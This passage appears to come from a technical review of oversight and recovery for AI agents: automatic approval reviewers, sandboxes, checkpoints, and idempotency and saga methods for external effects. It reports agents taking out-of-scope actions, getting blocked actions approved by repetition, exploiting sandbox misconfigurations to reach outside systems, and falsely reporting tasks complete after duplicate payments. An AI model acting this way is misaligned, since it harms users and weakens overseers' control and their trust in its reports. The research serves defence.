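This is the only comparison of the two methods on real work, but it covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't report what share of manual and auto mode sessions its systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Then 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions would be flagged and involve serious harm, compared with 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so manual approval would look slightly better. The same is true whenever auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely as manual ones to be flagged. Auto mode sessions could also be less likely to be flagged, in which case the true gap is wider than the reported one.

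Users also chose their own mode. People who adopted auto mode early may have been more skilled, or may have kept manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic advises. Either would make auto mode look safer than it is. But auto mode sessions probably contain more actions, so a comparison per action might favor auto mode more strongly. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded them. On balance, the result makes it unlikely that auto mode is far more dangerous than manual approval as people actually practice it, but it isn't good evidence that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

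### Several dangerous actions in one run

A catch rate is the probability of catching a single dangerous action, but a long run may include several. If the reviewer catches each with probability c, independently of the others, the probability that it catches all n is cⁿ. With three dangerous actions and a catch rate of 89%, that is 0.89³, or about 70%.

| Dangerous actions in the run | All stopped at 83% | At 89% | At 99% |
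|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 89% | 99% |
| 3 | 57% | 70% | 97% |
| 10 | 16% | 31% | 90% |

The 83% column is the March result on overeager actions. If the reviewer catches 89% of dangerous actions, six are enough to make it more likely than not that it misses at least one.

A reviewer's errors are probably not independent, though. If a reviewer takes "clean up the PR" as consent to one force-push, it will probably take it as consent to the next. The 132 actions that broke unstated rules in the study by Yang and colleagues also suggest that errors repeat, because a rule missing from the request is missing at every step of the run. A script with hidden effects looks equally harmless each time it runs. The reviewer may also share blind spots with the agent, particularly where the same model does both jobs, as in the Qwen Code set-up that Yang and colleagues tested.

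Chance still plays some part in an automatic reviewer's decisions. When Yang and colleagues put the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's reviewer three times, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. An agent that repeats a blocked action could therefore get it approved by chance.

If the reviewer's misses tend to occur in the same runs, it does better in most runs and much worse in a few than if the misses were independent. In the extreme case, it catches either all three dangerous actions or none. The chance of stopping all three then rises from 70% to 89%, but the chance of missing all three rises from about 0.1% to 11%. The average stays at 0.33 misses per run. The higher chance of missing all three may make little difference if the actions affect files that the developer can restore, but it matters a great deal if they are payments to a fraudulent account.

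Ending the run at the first denial would raise the chance of stopping all three dangerous actions from 70% to 89% in the independent case, because catching the first would also prevent the other two. But false alarms would also end runs. If 0.4% of harmless requests trigger one, a session with 104 reviewed requests would have about a one-in-three chance of ending because of a false alarm. That may be tolerable for internal tests of a new model, but few developers would accept it.

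### Does delegated approval still count as human control?

One view is that people keep control under an automatic reviewer because they still decide what it enforces. They can list trusted servers and write their own rules. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that the harness applies their rules about which actions to block, and which to ask them about, before the reviewer checks anything. If a user types "don't push", the reviewer should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. People can also choose when to delegate. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns auto mode off and checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Anthropic selected these customers for a promotional article, but the arrangement is sensible,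 just as a manager can set spending rules, let staff approve routine purchases and still control the budget.

The opposing answer is that writing rules is different from judging an action. Hossain and colleagues call the approval prompt the main point at which human judgment enters an agent's work. Auto mode removes most of those prompts and encourages the agent to continue without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Gaube and colleagues use a definition of oversight that requires a person to be able to recognize when to step in, and nobody can do that for an action they don't know about. Even a typed instruction such as "don't push" can be lost, because the reviewer finds it by rereading the conversation, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove it.

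The comparison with a manager also fails in unclear cases. Staff who are unsure whether a purchase is allowed can ask, and they know a lot about the company that nobody wrote down. The automatic reviewer makes its typical mistake in these cases, by wrongly treating the user as having already agreed.

Delegated approval preserves human control where people have stated limits, and much less of it elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the limits stated in the request, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action, so the reviewers had none to catch. In ordinary work, it is hard to know which limits to state. An engineering manager at the health company Garner told Vorwerck that he had set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. That rule is fairly easy to enforce because sending a message usually takes a particular tool, but nobody can write an equally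 simple rule against deleting something that a colleague still needs.

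## Sandboxes and checkpoints: making local work reversible

Deleting something that a colleague still needs does much less damage if someone can restore it. Of the file misuse reports in Zhong and colleagues' study that recorded whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent harm, usually lost data, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Sandboxes and checkpoints can make such outcomes less likely when an agent works on the user's own computer. A sandbox confines the agent's mistakes to a limited area, and a checkpoint saves the state of the agent and its environment so that a run can return to it.

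### What a sandbox limits

A coding agent normally runs commands with the privileges of the developer who started it, so it can read or change almost anything the developer can. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common kind of sandbox, the container. The harness starts the container with the software the task needs, runs the agent's commands inside it and removes it when the task ends. The operating system gives programs in the container their own view of the computer's files and running programs.

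A sandbox can limit access to:

- **Files.** The project folder can be writable and the system's settings read-only, while the developer's personal documents don't appear at all.
- **The network.** The harness can cut the connection, or send all traffic through a program outside the sandbox that only lets through requests to approved addresses.
- **Credentials.** The safest course is to leave passwords and keys out. If the agent needs a service that requires a key, a program outside the sandbox can hold the key and make the request.

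These limits apply to what a program does, however the command is worded, so a read-only folder also stops the workarounds that get past command rules.

A sandbox also replaces many small decisions with one made in advance. For example, a developer who makes only the project folder writable decides at once where thousands of possible file operations can make changes. In OpenAI's snapshot, about 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. However, the developer has to set the boundary before anyone knows what the task will require.

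Sandboxes that were too strict or too loose contributed to 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. The strict ones blocked tests, builds or access to a graphics processor. In the loose ones, agents deleted project files they had permission to change or leaked credentials stored in the sandbox.

In a comparison of six harnesses, Codex and Cursor turned the sandbox on by default and offered to rerun a failed command outside it. Three others, including Claude Code, made the sandbox optional, and one had no sandbox. Repeated offers to leave the sandbox can lead users to turn it off, much as repeated approval prompts do.

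### Staging changes until a person reviews them

The project usually has to be inside the sandbox, where the agent can damage it. Staging protects the project by holding the agent's changes in a separate area until a person accepts them. With copy-on-write, the agent reads the original files, and the system copies a file only when the agent first changes it. This avoids copying the whole project first, which is slow for large projects. The person then reviews the differences between the originals and the staged versions, and either commits the changes to the originals or discards them.

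Many developers already keep a project's history in Git, a version control program, but Git stores that history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. Git also doesn't track files the developer has told it to ignore or files outside the project, where Zhong and colleagues found 42% of the harm they classified by location.

They built YoloFS to close that gap. It is a filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and finds files, and it sits between the agent and everything on the disk. Suppose the agent builds a program that uses a malicious outside component:

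1. The agent runs the build command without an approval prompt.
2. The component tries to read the user's login key. YoloFS holds the attempt and asks the user about that particular file, because nothing can undo the reading of a secret. If nobody answers in time, it denies access.
3. The component changes a settings file. YoloFS stages the new version and leaves the original alone.
4. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed and which access it blocked. The agent can return to the previous snapshot and try a different component.
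5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can do neither.

The user's answer in step 2 can become a lasting rule for that file or folder, such as "read-only" or "ask before writing". The rule applies to every command, so it avoids the problem with "always allow" rules that cover any Python program.

YoloFS keeps the contents of staged files in one place and a map in memory that links each file name to its current version. Renaming a large file changes only the map. A journal records every change to the map, and a snapshot is a marker in that journal. To return to a snapshot, YoloFS replays the relevant entries and rebuilds the old map. It keeps the abandoned entries so the user can still see what the agent tried and undid.

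### What the YoloFS tests found

Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Ordinary Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it accepted the effects as normal, but they were still only staged, so a user could have rejected them.

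Showing the agent what a command had done clearly helped, but the conditions were favorable because the projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, where an unexpected deletion stands out. The experiment also didn't test whether people would catch the three cases that the agent accepted. In one, an installation script replaced the project's settings with standard ones, a change the agent considered "safe and expected". The project's owner might know that the old settings mattered, but could also miss the change if it came at the end of a long list.

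On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without. YoloFS also cut the average number of user interactions per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex, with its ordinary sandbox, also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so the advantage of YoloFS over a sandbox is reversibility, not fewer prompts. A program answered the prompts by always choosing "allow", and "don't ask again" where possible, so the test doesn't show how a more cautious user would fare.

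YoloFS adds little delay. In a test based on Linux kernel development, the main delay it added was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. Nobody can review that many files individually. Most were probably copies of existing source code or build output, so a practical review screen would have to separate those from the agent's own edits.

### Why a checkpoint needs the context as well as the files

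YoloFS can return files to an earlier state, but the model's context still describes everything that happened afterwards. A full checkpoint therefore saves both the agent's context and the state of its environment at the same moment.

Suppose an agent has to convert a project's settings from settings.ini to a new file, config.json. It creates the new file, deletes the old one and then discovers that half the settings are missing. It returns to a checkpoint from before the conversion:

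| What the system restores | What the context describes | What is on the disk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | A finished conversion | settings.ini | The agent tries to repair config.json, which no longer exists |
| Context only | A conversion not yet started | An incomplete config.json | The agent looks for settings.ini, which is gone, along with half the settings |
| Both | A conversion not yet started | settings.ini | The agent may make the same mistake again |

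Restoring both the environment and the agent's context to a checkpoint keeps them consistent, but it also erases what the agent learned from the failed attempt. The agent therefore needs a note from that attempt recording what it learned.

### How AgentRewind returns to an earlier decision

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that restores both parts and adds such a note. It works between the agent and its environment:

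1. **Record.** At each model decision t, AgentRewind saves a checkpoint dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ), where cₜ is the context and sₜ is the state of the project folder. It stores the file versions outside the project.
2. **Choose.** When the agent decides that it is stuck, it requests a list of up to 80 earlier checkpoints. Each entry summarizes what the model did next and which files changed. The agent picks one, dₖ.
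3. **Write a note.** The agent summarizes what it learned, such as an assumption that proved false and a different method to try.
4. **Restore.** AgentRewind removes files created since dₖ, brings back deleted ones and reverses edits. It also replaces the current context with cₖ. It copies earlier model outputs and tool results from its log and doesn't run the commands again, since that could repeat their outside effects.
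5. **Continue.** AgentRewind adds the notes from all abandoned attempts to the restored context, and the model makes a new decision.

In this design, the agent decides when to go back and how far. The log keeps the abandoned attempts, so a person can still inspect them. The method doesn't require the agent to make the choice, and in Planarian, the system Guo and colleagues built, both users and agents can run the restore command.

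Restoring the context can also weaken human control by erasing instructions. If a developer types "leave the payment code alone" after decision k, returning to cₖ removes that message, and the agent will follow the instruction only if its note mentions it. As with compaction, lasting limits should therefore be kept outside the context.

### Results on MettleBench

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on MettleBench, their own set of 82 long engineering tasks. Each task has 5 to 12 ordered requirements, and the agent must meet all of them without seeing the full list. When it submits its work, a program reports the first unmet requirement, and the agent can try again. The run fails if five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement.

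They compared four approaches:

- **Continue:** the agent keeps working from its current state.
- **Restart:** after a failed submission, the agent begins again with the original files and a record of earlier failures.
- **Safety review:** the agent continues as in the first approach, but a separate model checks each action and can block it.
- **AgentRewind:** the agent can return to any earlier decision.

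These are the average success rates over three runs with two OpenAI models:

| Approach | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind did best with both models, although with GPT-5.4 mini its lead over restarting could be due to chance. Its advantage was modest on the tasks that took the fewest steps under Continue and larger on the rest. This fits the idea that returning to a good intermediate state matters more when there is more work to lose.

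In one task, the agent had to repair Astropy, a library for astronomy, and then build a catalog of image files. Six files were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. Under Continue, the agent ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which replaced the broken files with valid ones. It later made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. Restarting recovered the originals each time but discarded the finished repairs, and 26 restarts produced no complete solution. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, but it returned to just before the catalog step and reran that step with the right setting. It kept its repairs and met all ten requirements.

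Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No notes from failed attempts | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

The last two versions did worse than Continue, which never goes back. A partial restore can therefore do more harm than no restore, at least when the agent uses it freely. Without notes, the agent probably repeated its mistakes, whereas under Continue the record of those mistakes stayed in its context.

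Guo and colleagues designed Planarian to keep the context and add a message about the restored state. This preserves everything the agent learned and any instructions the user sent. The 65.9% figure suggests that leaving the abandoned attempt in the context can confuse the model, but it isn't conclusive because Zhuang and colleagues didn't test Planarian's method.

### What these results mean for safety

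MettleBench measures whether an agent finishes its work, not how much harm it causes. The poor result for safety review therefore doesn't show that checking actions beforehand makes agents less safe. The reviewer was a small, 4-billion-parameter model, and the set-up blocked an action whenever the reviewer failed to give a usable answer. The reviewer was also told to block destructive actions, but some tasks require them, such as erasing leaked passwords from a project's history. A better reviewer might have blocked far fewer legitimate actions.

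The tasks also suit AgentRewind because many involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, and a program alerts the agent when it has failed. In everyday work, an agent may not realize that anything is wrong. In 68% of the misuse cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. An agent that is unaware of a problem has no reason to rewind, so a person or an outside test has to detect it.

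The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. The agent succeeded on 83.1% of them with AgentRewind, 78.7% with Continue, and 70.8% with restarting. Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had failed under Continue and had the agent try again from the same state. It completed 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without it.

### What frequent snapshots cost

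AgentRewind saves files but not running programs. Suppose the agent starts a test server, which loads the project's settings into memory. Restoring the settings file doesn't change what the server has already loaded, so the next test may run with settings that are no longer on the disk.

CRIU, a Linux tool, and DMTCP can both save running programs. According to *TClone* (2026), CRIU freezes an application and records its processes, memory and open files, but this is too slow for agents that explore many alternatives. Neither tool was built to restore files and memory together at nearly every step of an agent's work.

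Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, extend CRIU to make checkpointing faster. They found that one step by a coding agent changed on average 12.2% of its process's memory and about 0.005% of its files, so saving everything each time is wasteful.

DeltaBox stores files in layers. At each checkpoint, it freezes the layer with the latest changes and adds an empty one on top. To roll back, it switches to the older layers. To checkpoint memory, it makes a frozen copy of the running process that shares unchanged memory with the original. CRIU also writes a copy to disk in the background, in case DeltaBox later removes the frozen copy to free memory.

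The average times in their tests were:

| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |
| CRIU, with a separate copy of the files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox, which saves a whole virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B, which also saves a whole virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| Copying the original files and rerunning every command | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model's next response, so the agent loses no time. E2B pauses the agent instead, and a pause of 1.07 seconds after each action would add about 26 minutes to a very long session of 1,438 actions. The CRIU method can also do most of its saving during the wait, which leaves a delay of about 0.09 seconds per checkpoint, or roughly two minutes over the session.

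Someone who wants to undo an occasional mistake can easily accept two extra minutes. DeltaBox's much greater speed matters more for automated search, in which an agent tries many alternatives and goes back after almost every step. When Dong and colleagues tested this kind of work, saving and restoring took more than 40% of the running time with E2B and CubeSandbox. Planarian, which combines CRIU with file snapshots, added only 1% to 3% to the completion time of system and database administration tasks.

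The storage that checkpoints use can become a problem before the time they take does. Without cleanup, memory use in DeltaBox grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can skip the full snapshot after actions that only read files, which accounted for 77% of checkpoints in one test, and it can limit the number of frozen copies. It also deletes checkpoints that the search can no longer return to. That rule wouldn't suit human oversight, because a person may discover a mistake hours later and want a checkpoint that the agent no longer needed.

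The four systems save different things, so "checkpoint" on a product's feature list doesn't tell a user what they can get back:

| System | Files | Running programs | The model's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | All files the agent can reach | Not saved | Left as it is |
| AgentRewind | Most of the project folder | Not saved | Restored, with notes added |
| DeltaBox | The project folder | Saved | Restored only if it is in a saved process |
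| Planarian | Everything in the container | Saved | Kept, with a message about the restore |

AgentRewind doesn't save files that hold secrets, such as a project's list of passwords. This keeps the secrets out of its stored history, but it also means AgentRewind can't restore a password file that the agent overwrites.

### Where a local restore stops working

A restore doesn't undo changes outside the computer. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that updates records in a remote database and writes a local report about the changes. If the user restores only the local files, the report disappears but the database changes remain. Restoring in AgentRewind or DeltaBox also doesn't undo network requests or calls to outside services.

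A sandbox's protection also depends on how it is configured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the environment to the open internet. When Anthropic reviewed other recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find that models had taken advantage of various configuration mistakes, but none of these cases compromised systems outside the sandbox.

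An operator who tells the model that it is offline still needs to check that it is. Before each run, the operator can start a harmless program in the sandbox and confirm that the program can't reach an outside address or a forbidden file. A single test at installation isn't enough, because someone may later change the settings to get a blocked task working.

Some openings in a sandbox are deliberate, because useful work often needs things outside it. Developers' tools read settings from the user's home folder, and installers may write to folders shared by the whole computer. An agent may also need to download components, read websites or publish finished work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far.

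Each opening in the sandbox should be as narrow as the task allows. An agent that needs one software component can have access to just the site that supplies it, rather than the whole internet. Most of the actions that no local checkpoint can undo probably pass through these openings.

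## Undoing effects outside the sandbox

Restoring a local checkpoint leaves outside effects in place and can cause the agent to repeat them. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent makes the transfer and then asks another service to confirm the receipt. That service returns a garbled response, and the agent crashes. The harness restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer, so the agent's context has no record of the transfer. The agent makes it again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

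### Why the bank pays twice

Payment systems have a standard protection against accidental repeats. The program that requests a payment attaches a unique reference number, and the bank pays only once for each number. An ordinary program can save the number before it sends the request and reuse it if it retries after a crash.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this protection fails for agents. After a restore, the model writes the request again and generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the second transfer as a new payment. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output doesn't reliably help, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

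They tested this with Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one, so the restore clearly caused the duplicates. With only 10 trials of each kind, the true rate of double payments after a restore could be as low as about 74%, and other models may behave differently.

Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and products and found reports of problems with outside effects in all of them. For example, LangGraph ran tools again when it resumed a run, CrewAI resent emails, and retries in n8n repeated charges. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The reports don't show how often these problems occur, and some describe ordinary software bugs unrelated to a restore.

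### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give formal definitions of reversible, compensable and irreversible actions, and add a fourth class for actions that change nothing:

| Class | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I: Idempotent | The action leaves the outside world unchanged | Reading a file, querying a database |
| R: Reversible | An inverse action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, setting a flag |
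| K: Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but another action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket with a cancellation fee |
| X: Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting unique data without a backup |

An action a is reversible if it has an inverse a⁻¹ such that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) = id, meaning that doing a and then a⁻¹ has the same result as doing nothing.

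The name of class I, "idempotent", is confusing because programmers usually use the word for any action that has the same effect whether it is done once or twice. Marking an account as closed fits that definition but still changes the account. Zhai and colleagues put only read-only actions in the class, so "read-only" is a clearer name.

They also define a reversibility ratio for a task T:

ρ(T) = (number of available tools in class I or R) ÷ (number of available tools)

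For example, a travel agent might have five tools, which search for flights (I), place a refundable hold on a flight (R), reserve a car with free cancellation (R), reserve a hotel with a cancellation fee (K) and send an email (K or X). Its ratio would be 3/5, or 0.6.

The ratio can be calculated before the run starts, so it is useful for comparing set-ups, but it counts tools, not calls. If the agent makes 96 searches and uses each of the other tools once, 98 of its 100 actions are read-only or reversible. Zhai and colleagues derive that, if an agent uses its tools about equally often, a run of n actions should contain on average at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that are hard or impossible to undo. The formula would give 40 here, but the run contains only 2 because most of the calls are searches.

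A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it can't undo an action if the tools provide no way to undo it. Once an email is sent, for example, better planning won't bring it back. To make recovery easier, developers have to change the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel an order or by delaying irreversible steps.

### Cases that change class

An action's class can change over time. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes a category for actions that can be undone exactly only while some condition holds. For example, a hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday is reversible on Thursday but compensable on Saturday.

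Deleting a sent message almost exactly undoes sending it if nobody has read it yet. Once someone has, deletion removes the text but not the reader's knowledge, so sending the message is compensable if a correction would be enough and irreversible otherwise. If the harness can't detect whether anyone has read the message, it should treat it as read.

A refund compensates for a payment but doesn't undo it, even when every dollar comes back, because the customer may have been overdrawn in the meantime and both transactions stay on record. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate for this reason. If the recipient has spent the money and won't return it, the payment is irreversible in practice.

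If an agent publishes a password, the password's owner can prevent further use by changing it. That is enough if nobody has used the password yet, but it does nothing about files that a stranger has already copied. A leaked medical record is worse because the patient can't replace their medical history.

Researchers disagree about how to classify even ordinary email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats it as irreversible. Treating email as irreversible is safer if a harness has to assign one class to the whole email tool, because it's impossible to know in advance which messages a correction would repair.

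### Idempotency keys and a log of effects

Suppose an agent arranging a trip reserves a hotel, a rental car and a flight, then emails the itinerary to the traveler. The car is free to cancel, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend the email.

The agent reserves the hotel, but the network loses the hotel's reply. The agent sees only a timeout, so it doesn't know whether it has a room. An idempotency key solves this the way the bank's reference number does. The hotel makes one reservation for each key and answers any repeat with the original result, so the agent can safely try again.

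For this to work after a restore, the harness should supply the key, not the model. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) computes the key from the task, the tool's name and the details of the call, so an identical call always gets the same key. But the key changes if the model changes a detail, such as the wording of a special request. And if the traveler wants two identical rooms, the hotel may treat the second reservation as a repeat of the first.

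A log of released effects can help when the model rewords a call after a restore. The harness stores the log outside the checkpoint, so the restore doesn't erase it. Zheng and colleagues propose that a second model compare each call made after the restore with the log. If only incidental details differ, such as a reference number or a time, the harness returns the recorded result without sending anything. If the amount or recipient differs, it blocks the call and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of the run. They haven't built this system yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call.

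If the harness crashes after sending a request but before recording the reply, the log shows an attempt with an unknown outcome. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recommends resending only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, its system records the case for audit or compensation. This avoids booking a hotel room twice but may leave the traveler without a room until somebody checks.

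### How well keys work

Keys prevent duplicates only if the outside service supports them. Sah and colleagues tested agents on 12 tasks involving services such as payments, cloud computing and customer records, and dropped the reply to a call that had already taken effect. When the harness simply retried the call, 53% of trials with two small open models produced a duplicate. Adding keys lowered the rate only to 45%, because just 3 of the 12 tasks used a service that supported them.

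In a follow-up with two commercial models, all 12 services supported keys. The share of trials that recovered correctly rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates. These figures include only trials where the agent could do the task without a fault. In the test with small models, a log on the agent's side with no way to check the outside service did little better than blind retrying (44% against 43%).

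An agent could instead check whether the first attempt worked before trying again. Li tested this on six simulated services. These are the results for frontier models with instructions to perform each action exactly once:

| What happened to the request | Share of episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted on it, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way when the agent saw a timeout | 56% |
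| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

Checking works well when the effect is already visible. But if the hotel hasn't yet received the request, the agent finds no reservation and books again, and then the first request arrives, so the traveler has two reservations. Li proves that checking alone can't prevent this unless the agent knows how long a request can take to arrive. The proof compares a lost request with a late one. The agent observes the same thing in both cases, so retrying may create a duplicate, and not retrying may leave the traveler without a room.

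When Li added an optional key to every action that changes something, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In each remaining case, the agent had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it when retrying. Agents therefore use keys quite well when they remember the first attempt. An agent restored to an earlier checkpoint doesn't remember it, so Li's figures probably understate the problem in the double-payment example.

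A person who relies on the agent's final report is unlikely to discover a duplicate. In Li's tests, 90% of the runs with a duplicate ended with the agent reporting that it had completed the task.

Keys also don't repair a change that stops halfway. Sah and colleagues interrupted four multi-step changes, and neither retrying nor using keys led to a correct recovery in any trial. Checking first led to recovery in 26% of trials, all from one cloud task where the agent could see which part had finished and safely do the rest.

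### Sagas: compensating in reverse order

Now suppose the hotel and car reservations succeed, but the flight is full. Retrying won't help, and the traveler doesn't want a hotel in a city they can't reach. Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced a method for such cases in 1987, which they called a saga. It divides a long job into steps, each with a compensating action:

1. T₁ reserves the hotel. Its compensation, C₁, cancels the hotel and pays the fee.
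2. T₂ reserves the car. C₂ cancels the car.
3. T₃ books the flight and fails.
4. The system runs C₂ and then C₁.

In general, if step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂ and so on back to C₁. It runs them in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to groups of agents. It records what each step did, how to compensate for it and which other steps depend on it. If the flight fails, it uses these dependencies to work out which bookings to cancel instead of relying on a model's memory of a long conversation. According to Kang and colleagues, SagaLLM creates the compensating actions when it plans the work and uses a language model to write their logic. Developers don't have to write each one, but the model may propose a cancellation that the hotel doesn't offer.

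Kang and colleagues describe a related design in STRATUS, a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services. STRATUS divides a repair into short transactions and records its actions in a stack. It uses a severity score to decide whether to keep the result of each transaction. If it rejects the result, an undo agent reverses the actions, starting with the latest. A failed repair should therefore leave the service no worse than before, provided that every action has a working inverse and the score captures the damage. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research in this field, notes that the evidence for practices of this kind comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

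Sagas break down in three common ways.

The first is that some steps cannot be undone. If the agent emailed the itinerary and then failed to book the flight, no compensation can unsend the email. In a test by Mohammadi and colleagues, an agent's workflow failed for one of five reasons. With sagas, 400 of 500 emails from the failed workflows still went out.

A compensating action can also fail. The hotel's cancellation service may be down, or the free cancellation period may have ended while the agent was trying other flights. The system then has to retry the cancellation, and if it loses the reply, it can't tell whether the request went through, just as with the original booking. Refunds therefore need idempotency keys, just like payments.

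Finally, other people may act on the effect before the system compensates for it. The hotel may turn away another guest, or the traveler's colleague may book the same hotel to be nearby. Canceling the reservation doesn't undo either. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their own system has this limit, because outsiders can see a reservation as soon as the agent makes it. People are more likely to act on the reservation the longer it stands, so a saga that runs within seconds is much more likely to cancel it in time than a person who finds the mistake the next morning.

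### Holding effects until a commit point

The system can hold the email until the bookings have succeeded, instead of compensating for it afterward. The moment when the system releases the held effects is called the commit point.

In Atomix, the agent makes the hotel and car reservations immediately, because the system can cancel them later. When the agent sends the email, Atomix holds it and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking succeeds, Atomix releases the email. If the booking fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order. Before committing, Atomix also waits for any earlier work on the same bookings to finish, so that two agents don't act on outdated information.

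In the email test, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Emails sent from 500 failed workflows |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

All of these methods also delivered every email from 500 successful workflows, so Atomix didn't get its result by blocking everything. Two other methods that hold effects also let no emails through from unsuccessful workflows, but they needed more code for each tool. Holding the email seems to be what matters, and Atomix's main advantage is that it makes this easier to set up.

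Atomix had a smaller advantage in recovering from faults. Mohammadi and colleagues gave an agent 30 simulated customer service tasks and made each tool call fail with 30% probability, far more often than most real services fail. The agent finished 57% of the tasks cleanly with Atomix and 53% when it returned to a checkpoint and replayed, a difference of one task. With sagas and the remaining methods, it finished 0% to 7%. The researchers built their own versions of the competing methods, so these results don't directly measure commercial products.

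Cordon holds effects outside the sandbox until it has checked the whole task. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent investigating an outage, which reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to the team. Each step looks reasonable, but the key may end up in the message through the summary. Cordon records which earlier results each step used, so it can detect that the message draws on the logs and hold it.

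Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led to a harmful effect. Cordon stopped all 45 effects before they happened, while checks modeled on existing defenses stopped 14. Because the researchers designed the tasks themselves, this result shows that Cordon handles the kinds of risk it was built for, not that it would catch every risk in ordinary work. On two sets of harmless tasks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

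The added delay was modest. Average task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a preset policy approved the risky effects, and fell to 23.6 seconds when the policy rejected them, partly because the rejections ended some tasks early. A human reviewer would usually take longer than the policy.

### What a commit point cannot do

A commit point controls when an effect happens, but it doesn't make the effect reversible. If the agent wrote the wrong date in the itinerary and all three bookings succeeded, Atomix would still release the email. Mohammadi and colleagues leave catching such errors to a separate test that developers can attach before the commit.

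Some effects can't be held until the end of a task because the agent needs their results to continue. If an agent emails a hotel to ask about wheelchair access, it can't choose a room until somebody replies. Holding the email would stall the run, so the system has to release it early or switch the agent to other work.

Long runs make this harder because a thousand-action run with one commit point at the end could hold its first email for hours and then release dozens of effects at once. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping only effects that must succeed or fail together, which usually means one phase of the work. The three bookings and the itinerary belong in one group, but a restaurant reservation for the following week doesn't.

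Even a well-chosen group can end up half finished. Suppose the commit releases an email to the traveler and a payment to a tour guide. If the email goes out and the payment fails, Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records what went out. Software on the agent's side can't guarantee that both happen or neither does unless the email and payment services support a shared commit procedure, which most don't.

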